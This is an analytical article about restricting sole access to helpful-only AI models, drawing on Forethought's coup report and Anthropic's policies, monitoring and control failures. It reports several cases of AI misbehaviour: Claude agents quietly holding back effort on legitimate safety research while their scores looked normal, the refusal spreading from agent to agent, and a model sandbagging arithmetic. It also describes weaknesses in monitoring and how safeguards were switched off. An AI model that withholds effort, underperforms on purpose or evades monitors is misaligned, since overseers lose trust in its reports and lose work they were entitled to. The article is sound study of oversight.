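# Should any one person or small group be allowed to use frontier AI models without guardrails?

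## Helpful-only models and what Forethought proposed

A helpful-only model is a version of an AI model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. If a user asks it how to culture a dangerous pathogen, it tries to answer. Companies that build the strongest ("frontier") models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, make such versions for testing and research. The public gets a version with guardrails. These are everything that stops a model from helping users cause harm: training to refuse, separate programs that block prohibited requests, and monitoring of use.

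The case for limiting who may use a model without guardrails comes mainly from *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the consequences of advanced AI. In it, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that a person with sole control of a sufficiently capable model could use it to seize a state, because AI systems would do the work that earlier plotters needed soldiers, officials and engineers to do.

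### How a helpful-only model comes about

Developers build an assistant in stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. It can then continue a document but does not reliably do what a user asks, which it learns in post-training. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes pretraining on general data, then post-training on tasks, tool use and demonstrations of correct refusals. Input filters come last and are separate from the model.

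Leaving out the refusal demonstrations does not always produce a helpful-only model. Researchers in MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, two training programs for AI safety research, tested this in 2026 for *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning*. They took open-source models that had only been pretrained and taught them to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics transcripts. Some of the models still often refused harmful requests, presumably because the pretraining text already contained many examples of chatbots declining to help.

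Developers also train models to answer unsafe requests. In a passage that Forethought quotes, OpenAI says its research models are "actively post-trained to be helpful" even when the answer would be unsafe, and that they lack the extra safety training its launched models receive. Another method is to take a finished model and train it to stop refusing. The MATS and Anthropic Fellows researchers did this to Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models by fine-tuning them (training them further on a narrow set of examples) to comply with harmful prompts. They mixed in mathematics problems to preserve general ability.

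A helpful-only model can differ from the public model in more than its refusals. In experiments for *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a helpful-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 7% on a measure of misaligned answers before any further training, and fine-tuning on some harmless data raised the score as much as threefold. *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning* reports that helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally wrote that it wanted fewer restrictions, while helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful prompts. Most of the versions tested kept helping with harmful requests even when instructed to refuse in the system prompt, which contains an operator's standing instructions to a model. A company therefore cannot count on a system prompt to restore such a model's guardrails. Training models on a written description of a coherent helpful-only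 character reduced most of these faults, which suggests that they come from crude training and are not inherent in helpful-only models.

### Refusal training, classifiers and monitoring

Refusal training changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone who copies the weights also copies the refusals and has to alter the weights to remove them. A blocking classifier is a separate program that reads a model's inputs and outputs and stops prohibited ones. Monitoring means that a person or another AI system logs and reviews what users do. Much of this happens afterwards, so it may prevent little directly, but it lets other people find out what users did.

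Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests and safeguards) for a model released that June, describes how classifiers work. They trigger on topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, on attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and on work towards building frontier AI. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model then answers and the user sees a notice. Programmers who call the model directly get a blocked request and a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

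Since these safeguards are separate, a company can remove one and keep the others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has certain safeguards relaxed and is directly available only to vetted people and organisations. Mythos still has its refusal training. In Anthropic's tests, it refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Mythos customers' access is therefore better described as reduced-safeguard than helpful-only, although the card at one point describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards". The card mentions a helpful-only version separately.

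One setting can also disable several safeguards at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a single internal flag switched off both blocking and logging.

Forethought mostly writes about "guardrail-free" models. Strictly speaking, a guardrail-free model has no refusals, classifiers or monitoring. A helpful-only model lacks refusal training, but it is not guardrail-free if its interface logs every request.

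### Why companies make them

AI companies make helpful-only models mostly to find out what their models can do, because refusals hide ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test of whether the model could run a harmful influence campaign on its own. The fully trained model refused the tasks, which showed nothing about its skill. The helpful-only version attempted them and fell well short of what an autonomous operation would need. When Anthropic ran its influence-campaign test on the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1, the model scored in the range that the company associates with its second tier of concern about manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Still, refusals would have hidden both results, and a thief or successful jailbreaker would get the model's underlying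 ability.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compared how companies tested for dangerous capabilities, found that as of mid-2025 some companies had tested helpful-only models, while others had reported no tests. Anthropic also has outside evaluators test versions of its models with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

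A second use is in research, where a helpful-only model should not resist helping to train a new model with different values, though an ordinary one might. But *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning* reports that when instructions set a goal that a high score would hinder, helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly on simple arithmetic much more often than the ordinary version. This is a problem for anyone who uses helpful-only models to measure capabilities, because removing refusals does not guarantee that a model shows everything it can do.

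### Exclusive access

Forethought was writing about AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, such as weapons development, cyber offence and strategic planning. It acknowledged in its report that the models of April 2025 fell far short of that. It used "AI-enabled coup" to mean, roughly, an illegitimate seizure of state power by one person or a small group who rely on advanced AI instead of human supporters.

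Three things would raise the risk. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse an illegal order, with AI systems loyal to one person. Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties, hidden dispositions to serve one person or group, which those systems might build into their successors. A few people could gain exclusive access to AI capabilities much stronger than anyone else's.

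Exclusive access is the danger most relevant to helpful-only models, and it can arise even if no one has put AI into the army or the ministries. Forethought expects it to develop in two ways. The first is concentration between AI projects. Training costs are rising, and the report cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Governments might also merge projects for security. Above all, the first company to automate AI research might gain a large lead over the rest. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that software improvements alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after full automation. At that pace, a company that held back a model for four months would have one as far ahead of the public's as ChatGPT was of GPT-2. A leading project would probably never release its most dangerous capabilities.

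Forethought acknowledges in a footnote that the recent trend was away from concentration. In a dataset of the most expensive models, four groups appear between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty after that. Forethought judged this trend weaker than the forces pushing towards concentration.

Access could also become concentrated within a project. In April 2025, employees had helpful-only models, and the public got restricted versions some months later. Forethought expected staff access to narrow as models grew more dangerous, for the good reason that fewer people should have access to a dangerous model. But the chief executive might be exempt. An executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use by arguing that it saves time or that logs create legal liability, and a head of state or a general could cite national security. Employees would find it hard to stop either. Once AI systems do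 the research, most human researchers would no longer need access, and might no longer be there to notice who had it.

Senior people also influence who gets computing power, so they could run more copies of a model than anyone else, or run it for longer. When the report came out, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do, so a small group might hold a large advantage without outsiders knowing.

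### Who should have a dangerous capability

Forethought compares four arrangements by the risk of a coup and the risk of proliferation, meaning that a capability reaches terrorists or foreign adversaries.

| Who can use the capability | Main danger | Forethought's advice |
|---|---|---|
| No one | Someone gets round the guardrails and becomes the sole user | Workable only if nobody can circumvent the guardrails |
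| One actor | A coup | Strongly against |
| Several trusted actors | One of them misuses it | Right for dangerous capabilities, with several parties monitoring use |
| Everyone | Proliferation | Right for most capabilities, where the risk is negligible |

"No one" looks like the safest choice, and it is the least stable. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse all help with designing weapons, whoever asks. If one executive can obtain a version without that training, the company has moved from the first row of the table to the second, perhaps without any colleague knowing. This is why a report about coups spends time on the internal security of AI companies. (Its advice on who should hold a capability varies with the capability.)

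Forethought offers several possible measures for guardrail-free models. A company could confine them to interfaces that log and monitor use, or require multi-party authorisation, where two or more people must approve access. Both measures depend on keeping the weights secure, since a person with a private copy can run it elsewhere. The security has to hold against even the most senior insiders, who are best placed to demand an exception. Companies could also, "more fundamentally", avoid training such models. They could instead fine-tune one when they need it for a particular evaluation, and perhaps delete it afterwards. A comment under the forum post *AI-enabled coups*, which announced the report, makes the same suggestion and adds that companies can plausibly train models that are very useful internally without being helpful-only.

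Forethought also notes that these measures leave a gap, because any fine-tuning run could remove a model's guardrails and technical staff constantly fine-tune models for ordinary research. It suggests two possible fixes, logging every run or automatically testing each model afterwards, and calls for more work on the problem.

### Three readings of the proposal

Nowhere does Forethought state a flat ban on helpful-only models. The strong advice against "one actor" concerns dangerous capabilities, whatever kind of model supplies them. The recommendation on guardrail-free models is to prevent *unauthorised* access, which leaves room for the authorised kind. It is fair to summarise the position as "no single actor should have sole control of a model without guardrails", but people who agree on that sentence could still want quite different rules:

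- **(a)** Nobody may use such a model alone. Each use needs another person's approval, or at the least a record that someone else reviews.
- **(b)** Nobody may have such a model while others lack it.
- **(c)** No such model should exist.

The text supports all three. Multi-party authorisation and logged interfaces serve (a), the advice to share capabilities serves (b), and the suggestion that companies not train guardrail-free models supports (c). However, a strict version of (c) would also forbid the temporary models that Forethought would allow for evaluations.

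Readings (a) and (b) can conflict. If a company gives a thousand employees a helpful-only model and keeps no logs, no executive has an edge over the staff, so (b) holds within the company. But any of those employees can ask alone for a pathogen or a cyberweapon, which (a) forbids. If the company instead takes the model away from the staff and runs it only when the chief executive and the head of security both approve, it satisfies (a). But those two people then have something nobody else has, and requiring both approvals gives no protection if they are plotting together.

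Reading (b) also leaves unclear who the "others" are. A thousand employees with equal access keep one another in check, but if their company is years ahead of every rival and of the government, together they are also a small group with exclusive access.

A company could satisfy both (a) and (b) by giving many people access and having several parties review each person's logs. Forethought recommends something close to this for dangerous capabilities. It works only if nobody, including the chief executive, can turn off the logging.

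## The arguments for and against the restriction

Forethought's case against letting one person control a helpful-only model comes down to five steps:

1. Seizing and keeping control of a state has always required many people to cooperate.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of those people.
3. An AI system that refuses to help with a coup restores some of the check that those people provided.
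4. A helpful-only model does not refuse.
5. A person with sole use of a sufficiently capable helpful-only model could therefore attempt a coup with hardly anyone in a position to say no. Nobody should have such use.

The first three steps are empirical: an interpretation of history, a forecast, and a claim about model behaviour that researchers can test. The fourth is nearly true by definition, although some helpful-only models still refuse many requests.

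Forethought's Tom Davidson told the podcast 80,000 Hours that more than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly outside mature democracies. Plotters also don't need most of the army. In episode *46* of AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why. Soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so plotters try to convince each unit that the others have already joined. They capture a radio station, announce victory and hope that nobody objects. A tenth of an army can win this way if the rest never find out how many of them disapprove.

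A coup can start with few active supporters, but it needs everyone else to go along, and afterwards the new rulers need people to run the country. Davidson cites Ghana, where a military regime became so unpopular that it eventually gave way to a more democratic one. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI might let rulers replace the people who stopped cooperating.

Davidson forecasts that AI will become good at persuasion before it becomes good at political strategy, because models train on vast numbers of conversations but see few clear records of which plan led to which result. If it develops both skills, a leader who secretly diverted 1% of an AI company's computing power to plotting could have "the equivalent of a million absolutely smart, hard-working people" on the job, he told 80,000 Hours.

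Someone who attempts a coup may not have planned one from the start. Forethought thinks the people most likely to attempt a coup want only a moderate amount of power at first, and that leaders might contemplate a coup only when they see a clear opportunity. A helpful-only model could provide that opportunity. For example, an executive who asks it how to keep regulators at a distance might get a list that includes options they had never considered.

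Davidson is unsure that sole use of a model would be enough for a coup, and a coup could also happen without it. A head of state could openly insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, without a private model or a brilliant strategy. Davidson thinks someone with exclusive access would most likely use it to work out how to get loyal AI systems into the army and the government. A rule restricting helpful-only models would make that harder, but it would not stop a president who can install such systems openly.

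### How likely is an AI-enabled coup?

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% when AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked him for a number, but called it "very made up". He reached it by separating what he expects to happen anyway from what he thinks probably won't. He expects very few companies to build superintelligent AI, and their leaders or the government to control it. He also thinks company leaders will probably use AI to increase their own influence, and gave the example of Elon Musk changing the prompts of xAI's chatbot, Grok, to promote political views Musk likes.

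A leader would also have to do something egregious, such as ordering a secret loyalty, and the plan would then have to work. Each of these seems to him less likely than not. If each has a 40% chance, the chance of both is 16%, which he treated as roughly 10%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because company leaders and heads of state could each attempt this.

The estimate has no end date and covers every kind of AI-enabled coup, so it can't be used to work out how much a rule about helpful-only models would help. Someone who thinks 1% is more accurate could still want the rule if it imposed little burden. The exact figure matters more if the burden is large.

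### One request under four arrangements

Suppose the chief executive of a leading AI company asks a model for a secret plan to escape oversight by the board and the government.

If an executive has sole access to a helpful-only model and nobody logs its use, the executive can have it draft a plan that covers which directors to replace, what to leave out of reports to regulators and which employees are likely to object. Without AI, the executive would have needed a lawyer, a lobbyist and a head of security, any of whom might have revealed the plan.

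If other people log and review the executive's use, the model still drafts the plan, but there is a record of it. How much that helps depends on who reads the record and what they are looking for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), one of the company's periodic accounts of dangers from its own models, describes how it monitors internal use. According to details quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, automated monitors flag worrying transcripts, and researchers read roughly 50 a week. The monitors check mainly for misbehaviour by the model, such as deceiving the user or sabotaging a task. They skip some non-coding use, though the company logs most of it. A model that wrote the executive's plan in an ordinary chat would be doing what the user wanted, so the plan might sit unread in the logs, or be read by someone who works for the executive.

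If many people have the same model, the executive still gets a plan, but directors and officials can ask the model how a chief executive might try to evade them. This helps only if they think to ask and have the power to act on the answer. The executive also keeps the advantages of the job, including the authority to dismiss people and a large say over computing power. Davidson described a similar limit in the military case, where people outside the chain of command can use their own AI for analysis but can't install it on the government's robots.

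If the only available model has guardrails, it will refuse to help the executive with the plot. The executive can then break the plan into innocent-looking questions about company law and board procedure, most of which a model ought to answer. Or the executive can ask engineers to make a version without guardrails, at least while humans still do that work. Either way, the plot becomes slower and probably easier to notice. But a refusal alone alerts nobody, so the board won't learn of the request unless someone also logs it.

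### Leaders could remove the rule

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that a leader could not remove others alone, such as government oversight or terms of service enforced by software. It adds that some safeguards become harder to abandon once a company has implemented them efficiently and argued for them well. Forethought also argues that leaders have a self-interested reason to want limits on everybody while they do not yet know who will end up with the strongest AI.

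The point about outside enforcement is the best of these replies, but it does not apply to a company's internal rule against letting anyone use a helpful-only model alone. A chief executive with a compliant board could quickly repeal that rule. Someone would still have to carry out the repeal, and colleagues might ask why. That is a real obstacle in a company staffed by humans, but it shrinks as AI takes over their work. The rule is therefore most useful if a company adopts it early and gives someone outside the company the power to enforce it.

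### Wider access would spread dangerous capabilities

One person having a dangerous capability may be a problem, but giving it to more people creates another, because some of them may build weapons or attack computer systems. Davidson told AXRP that he ranks AI-enabled coups above AI-assisted bioterrorism, though he said he had not thought about the comparison in depth. He argued that hardly anyone wants to kill everybody, and that nearly everyone with power wants defences against a pandemic. By contrast, he said, plenty of people want more power, and the leaders of AI companies will by default have the AI needed for a coup.

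This is convincing about motives but weaker as a ranking, because Davidson mostly compares lasting dictatorship with human extinction, and a pandemic can be a catastrophe without killing everyone. Anthropic, in a passage quoted by thezvi, estimates that even a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damages.

But Forethought advises sharing dangerous capabilities among several trusted parties rather than publishing them, and the first few additional holders provide most of the benefit. Davidson thinks two separate AI companies would provide much of the protection. Each could check the other's models for secret loyalties. An army could let one company's system control a robot and the other's shut it down. A hundredth holder would add little protection and would give thieves another target.

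### Anyone can strip an open-weight model

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with modest skill can retrain a copy to stop refusing requests. Barring a chief executive from using a helpful-only model may therefore seem pointless, since a student could make one at home.

Forethought's worry is that one group could have much more capable AI than everyone else. A model without guardrails that anyone can download may help a terrorist, but it gives a plotter no special advantage over the police, the courts or a rival company. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. While progress is steady, sole use of the best model gives its owner a lead of some months. If automated research speeds up progress as sharply as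 Davidson thinks it might, that lead could grow to years before anyone caught up.

This reply supports the restriction only in a narrower form, for models well ahead of anything public, including models that a company has not released. A helpful-only version of a model adds little to the risk of a coup if open-weight developers have already matched that model.

### Human takeover and AI takeover

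Some people worry most that AI systems will take control against everyone's wishes. If rule by a human dictator would be much less bad than that, preventing coups could be the wrong priority, or even harmful.

In a note to the forum post announcing the report, Davidson wrote that even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, the case for working on AI-enabled coups would be strong because so few people do. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a human takeover might end the competition that makes AI takeover likely, in which case it "might be the best thing that could happen to humanity". A further comment assigned a loss of 100 to AI takeover and 10 to human takeover. If a coup removed all risk of AI takeover, the loss would be 10 with the coup, and the expected loss without it would be 100 times the chance of AI takeover. The coup would therefore do less expected harm whenever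 that chance was above 10%.

The best reply in the thread is that a coup doesn't remove the risk of AI takeover. Someone who uses AI to seize a state has to trust the AI, and can't easily use people to keep it in check, because most people would oppose the plan. That makes it easy for AI systems with aims of their own to take over instead. Suppose AI takeover counts as a loss of 100 and human dictatorship as a loss of 10, and a coup lowers the chance of AI takeover from 20% to 15%. The expected loss is 20 without the coup and 23.5 with it, of which 15 comes from AI takeover and 8.5 from the dictatorship. To break even, the coup would have to cut the chance of AI takeover to about 11%.

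The same commenter added that if AI did seize a state and obediently hand it to the plotter, AI takeover was probably unlikely to begin with. A sceptic was not reassured, since the AI might keep using the human leader for a while and discard them later.

Davidson's rough figure for AI takeover is also 10%, at which a coup would only break even on the objectors' own assumptions. He has also argued that rule by a single person could be worse than AI takeover, and if he is right, the objection fails. Much of the work to prevent one danger also helps prevent the other. For example, logging the use of powerful models can expose both an executive plotting a coup and a misbehaving model. Davidson told AXRP that the main conflict is over whether to merge AI development into a single project. Limits on helpful-only models are also less clearly good for both, because researchers who work on AI takeover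 sometimes need such models.

### Safety research needs models that do not refuse

Researchers who want to prevent misbehaviour often have to produce it first, and a model that has learned to avoid harm may refuse to help. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report that this had happened at the company.

According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for software engineers, Anthropic set several Claude agents to look for training data that seems harmless to monitors but makes a model misaligned, meaning inclined to act against its developers' intentions. The agents worked mostly on their own, shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to an automatic scoring program. Researchers rarely spoke to the agents and instead followed their scores, datasets and summaries.

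One agent wrote in its reasoning that the task amounted to getting data past safety monitoring. It recognised that this was legitimate research in a controlled setting, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only polish the existing ones. It recorded the decision in the notebook, and other agents read the note and did the same. The scores still looked normal. After three days someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found that the refusal had spread to several agents.

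Although no safety defence failed, Anthropic was troubled that a model had held back effort on safety research without anyone noticing at first, and that the behaviour had passed from agent to agent. The company found out because the agents had written down what they were doing, and future agents might not do so.

thezvi took Claude's side, up to a point. Anthropic had asked for new ways to make models misaligned, which is about as dual-use as research gets, and it is not obvious that a model should agree. On this view Claude's mistake was to hold back quietly, and it should have been free to refuse openly. thezvi called the episode a process failure, perhaps with a failure of trust, and not an alignment failure.

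The incident complicates the arguments both for and against helpful-only models. It shows why a safety team might want one, but reluctance that spreads through a team of AI agents is also what one would hope for if their boss were planning a coup. However, Claude held back even though it accepted that the work was legitimate, so a company cannot assume that models will refuse only plotters.

Guardrails also seem to hinder safety research in smaller ways. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes an informal test, with 100 examples, in which models had to rewrite harmful requests as safe ones. Adding the words "for AI safety research" increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now well out of date. Classifiers can also get in the way. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that Anthropic's limits on frontier AI development will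 restrict some safety work too, because the two are so hard to tell apart.

Safety researchers have a good case for using models that refuse less, but a much weaker one for using them alone and without a record. Getting a second person's approval would take a research team some time, but it would not have stopped Anthropic's experiment. Not every project needs a model that never refuses. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists a separate assessment of a version of Claude Opus 4.6 "with reduced refusals".

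### Whose values does a refusing model enforce?

A model that can refuse its own developers acts on values that somebody chose. The argument for an obedient model is that people remain responsible for decisions and can correct them without the model's agreement. If the values it was trained on are mistaken, an obedient model at least does not resist changes to them. The argument for a model with values of its own is that a plotter needs obedience. Davidson's scenario of a company run by one person depends on AI systems that do the research and simply follow instructions.

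Forethought leans towards giving models some limits. It recommends that AI systems follow the law, and that those used for AI research refuse to help anyone get round security or insert secret loyalties. On AXRP, Filan objected that people can follow the law too closely. The United States began by illegally breaking away from Britain, and an AI system that always enforced the law might prevent the next good breakaway. The law can also be unclear. Filan joked that he was only 90% sure the American constitution, which provides for an army and a navy, allows an air force.

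Davidson accepted much of this. He said he had not thought much about how often lawbreaking has done good, and that a naive version of law-following AI might fix too much in place. But he saw no neutral alternative. If California declared independence and the army ran on AI, the army would have to back one side or stay out, and the people who built the AI would have decided which in advance, whether they meant to or not. He raised the possibility of having AI predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith.

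Companies also have interests of their own. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would continue to downgrade some requests for help with AI development. It did this partly because its terms of service forbid using its models to build competing systems, and partly because it did not want foreign adversaries to catch up with the United States. The company said the limits did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work. Whatever the merits of these reasons, the limits reflect one company's commercial and political choices, and enforcing them serves that company's interests.

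This is a good argument for keeping the list of refusals short and public, at least when a model deals with its own developers, but a poor one for having no list. Few people would defend an executive's right to a model that plants secret loyalties, and refusing to plant them would hardly hinder anyone's honest work.

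## What AI companies' own documents and incidents show

In April 2025, Forethought observed that employees of AI companies had helpful-only models while the public got restricted versions. Anthropic, at least, still makes such models, since it used helpful-only versions of Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in tests on influence campaigns. But the tests don't show who else in the company can use the models, or whether anyone has to approve their use. A company's internal rules, and cases where those rules failed, are better evidence.

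Anthropic has published both a policy that mentions its own chief executive and an account of several failures, so outsiders can examine its controls in some detail. The findings don't apply to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta, which set their own rules.

### A rule that would cover the chief executive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, has one column for what Anthropic plans to do and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest language about insiders is in the industry column.

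There, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The argument must cover internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products, and people who modify a model without permission. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy, with compartments, controls or monitoring to stop employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO", from bypassing it. This is very close to what Forethought asked for.

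The recommendation applies only once AI reaches Anthropic's "automated R&D" threshold. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold. thezvi reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model, called Model 2, could diagnose 62.8% of a set of hard problems from the company's past work. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would diagnose about 85%. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic calls it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

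Anthropic hasn't promised to follow the recommendation either. It argues that it can't commit to industry-wide measures alone, because if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development.

An appendix contains important exceptions, which depend on what competitors do. Anthropic aims to follow its industry recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If Anthropic has a model past the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up, it commits to requiring a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of those recommendations, and to delaying development if necessary. Exclusive access would be most dangerous in this situation, so the appendix may matter more for coups than anything in the main text. The commitment's weakness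 is that Anthropic has to recognise the situation, and the company warns that it will often lack the information to do so. The commitment also lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose.

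Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no such requirement for reports about the chief executive, though the board gets quarterly updates on all reports of breaches. A chief executive who used a helpful-only model alone might not breach the policy, because its limit on the chief executive is only a recommendation outside the cases in the appendix.

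### What Anthropic logs

Anthropic plans a measure, which it calls "eyes on everything", that could catch a plotter. The company intends to gather logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for security threats, training that departs from its constitution, and "concerning behavior by insiders", whether human or AI.

The target date is 1 January 2027, the same date Anthropic set in the May 2026 version of its roadmap. It is hard to tell how close the company is, since none of the twelve updates on the roadmap's goals logged in the October version is about this one. In that version, Anthropic describes the goal as "moving toward" such a state, which is easier to meet than the policy's "achieve".

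Even complete records of AI development might leave a gap. They would show that an executive had engineers train a helpful-only model, but they might not show that one asked an existing model how to replace three directors, because a conversation about the board isn't really AI development.

Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, and the company now signs all of its internal model traffic. Checking outputs this way could expose someone who secretly put an altered model behind the usual interface, but not an authorised person who misused an authorised model.

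Anthropic's existing monitoring, as of summer 2026, was extensive but patchy. In passages that thezvi quotes from the August risk report, Anthropic describes two main monitors, both of them Claude models:

- One covers most internal users' outputs when the model reasons at length. It reads everything from the most common agent tools and a 5% sample of other outputs with signs of tool use.
- The other reads a quarter of the prompts and outputs from the most common coding tools in which the model might take an action with real effects.

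Anthropic samples 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and 0.02% of all traffic, though not consistently. According to thezvi, the monitors skip any step where the model uses no tools. They would therefore miss a request for political advice, which requires no tools.

Anthropic also acknowledged that its set-up "offers some simple ways to disable monitoring". It was somewhat reassured that its models did not mention these weaknesses when asked to guess the most important ones, but the engineers who run the system don't have to guess. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for further weaknesses and found several, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. On reflection, thezvi did not consider this good news, because it means the company was tolerating worse ones.

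These figures are Anthropic's own. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assessed the report's section on misbehaving models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check the company's reasoning but couldn't confirm how much traffic the monitors actually read.

### Approval, and a model that only Anthropic has

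Several people at Anthropic review a new model before staff can use it. According to thezvi, the review of Model 2 was short and consisted mostly of discussions among the main people concerned, and the company first deployed the model only where the company had better controls.

A review like this approves a model for use in the company, not what each person does with it, so it falls short of multi-party authorisation. In an old roadmap goal, archived in *Previous goals*, Anthropic said that a single officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer, could, and usually would, allow temporary internal use of a model before an audit of its behaviour was complete. The officer then had to approve that use again within a reasonable time.

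Model 2 is also a small, real example of exclusive access. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has no plans to release it, so only the company's staff can use it. Outsiders know about its lead only because Anthropic chose to disclose it. Model 2 scored about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. That gap equals roughly a month of progress according to thezvi, who suspects the true lead is larger. A month is far less than the lead that worried Forethought.

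### The constitution does not restrain a helpful-only model

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. For an ordinary Claude model, this is the refusal Forethought wanted.

Anthropic wrote its constitution for its mainline, general-access models, and the constitution affects a model only through training. A helpful-only model receives training that conflicts with the constitution. Anthropic had planned to check a sample of its training data for serious conflicts with the constitution, starting with mainline models. It said it would later work to extend the check to all models in high-stakes use, including "internal-only models used for evaluation purposes".

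The extension no longer has a date. Anthropic retired the goal in October 2026, explaining that the check had found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching, and it no longer runs the check routinely. Dropping the routine check may be a sensible use of staff time for mainline models, but it doesn't help with the other models.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic disclosed several failures of its controls in its August 2026 risk report. Three of them concern who could use its models and who was monitoring that use.

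The largest gap involved Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where people converse with models and rate the answers. In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic from these platforms. The Next Web reported that the gap covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the participants, but Anthropic conceded that many of these vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers.

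The internal flag that switched off blocking also switched off logging, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts for misuse. It eventually ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message that people had sent in the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from deliberate tests of the models' safety. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

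That is fairly good evidence that nobody used the gap to build a weapon. But the search looked only for harmful biology, so a conversation about overthrowing a government would not have stood out. Anthropic concluded there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also retroactively raised its February rating of the risk from very low to low, because it had not considered the feedback platforms in that assessment.

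The case provides little direct evidence about coups, because when 50,000 people have the same access, none of them has an edge over the others. A missing classifier also doesn't make a model helpful-only. But the case does show that two safeguards can easily be removed at once, and that a company that wants them on can go a long time without noticing. An executive who wanted them off would need only one engineer to set a flag, and the engineer might think the change was routine.

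### The contractors' key to Mythos Preview

In April 2026 someone outside Anthropic warned the company about a second problem on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program call a model, and used it for things outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web, this access was available for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological requests.

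Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not take any weights or reach customer data or the core networks. The company reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. thezvi agreed that biological misuse was unlikely and worried more that someone might have used the model's answers to train a rival model.

The fast response supports Forethought's advice to keep powerful models behind an interface, because a company can cancel a key but can't recall a copy of the weights. The late discovery is less encouraging, because Anthropic's own systems did not flag the access, and without the tip the contractors might have kept it for longer.

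The incident tested protection against junior people with no authority over anyone at Anthropic. A chief executive wouldn't have to steal a key, and could tell the security team that the traffic was fine. So a company could fix this flaw completely and still have no protection against the threat that Forethought describes.

### Unmonitored agents on a sensitive cluster

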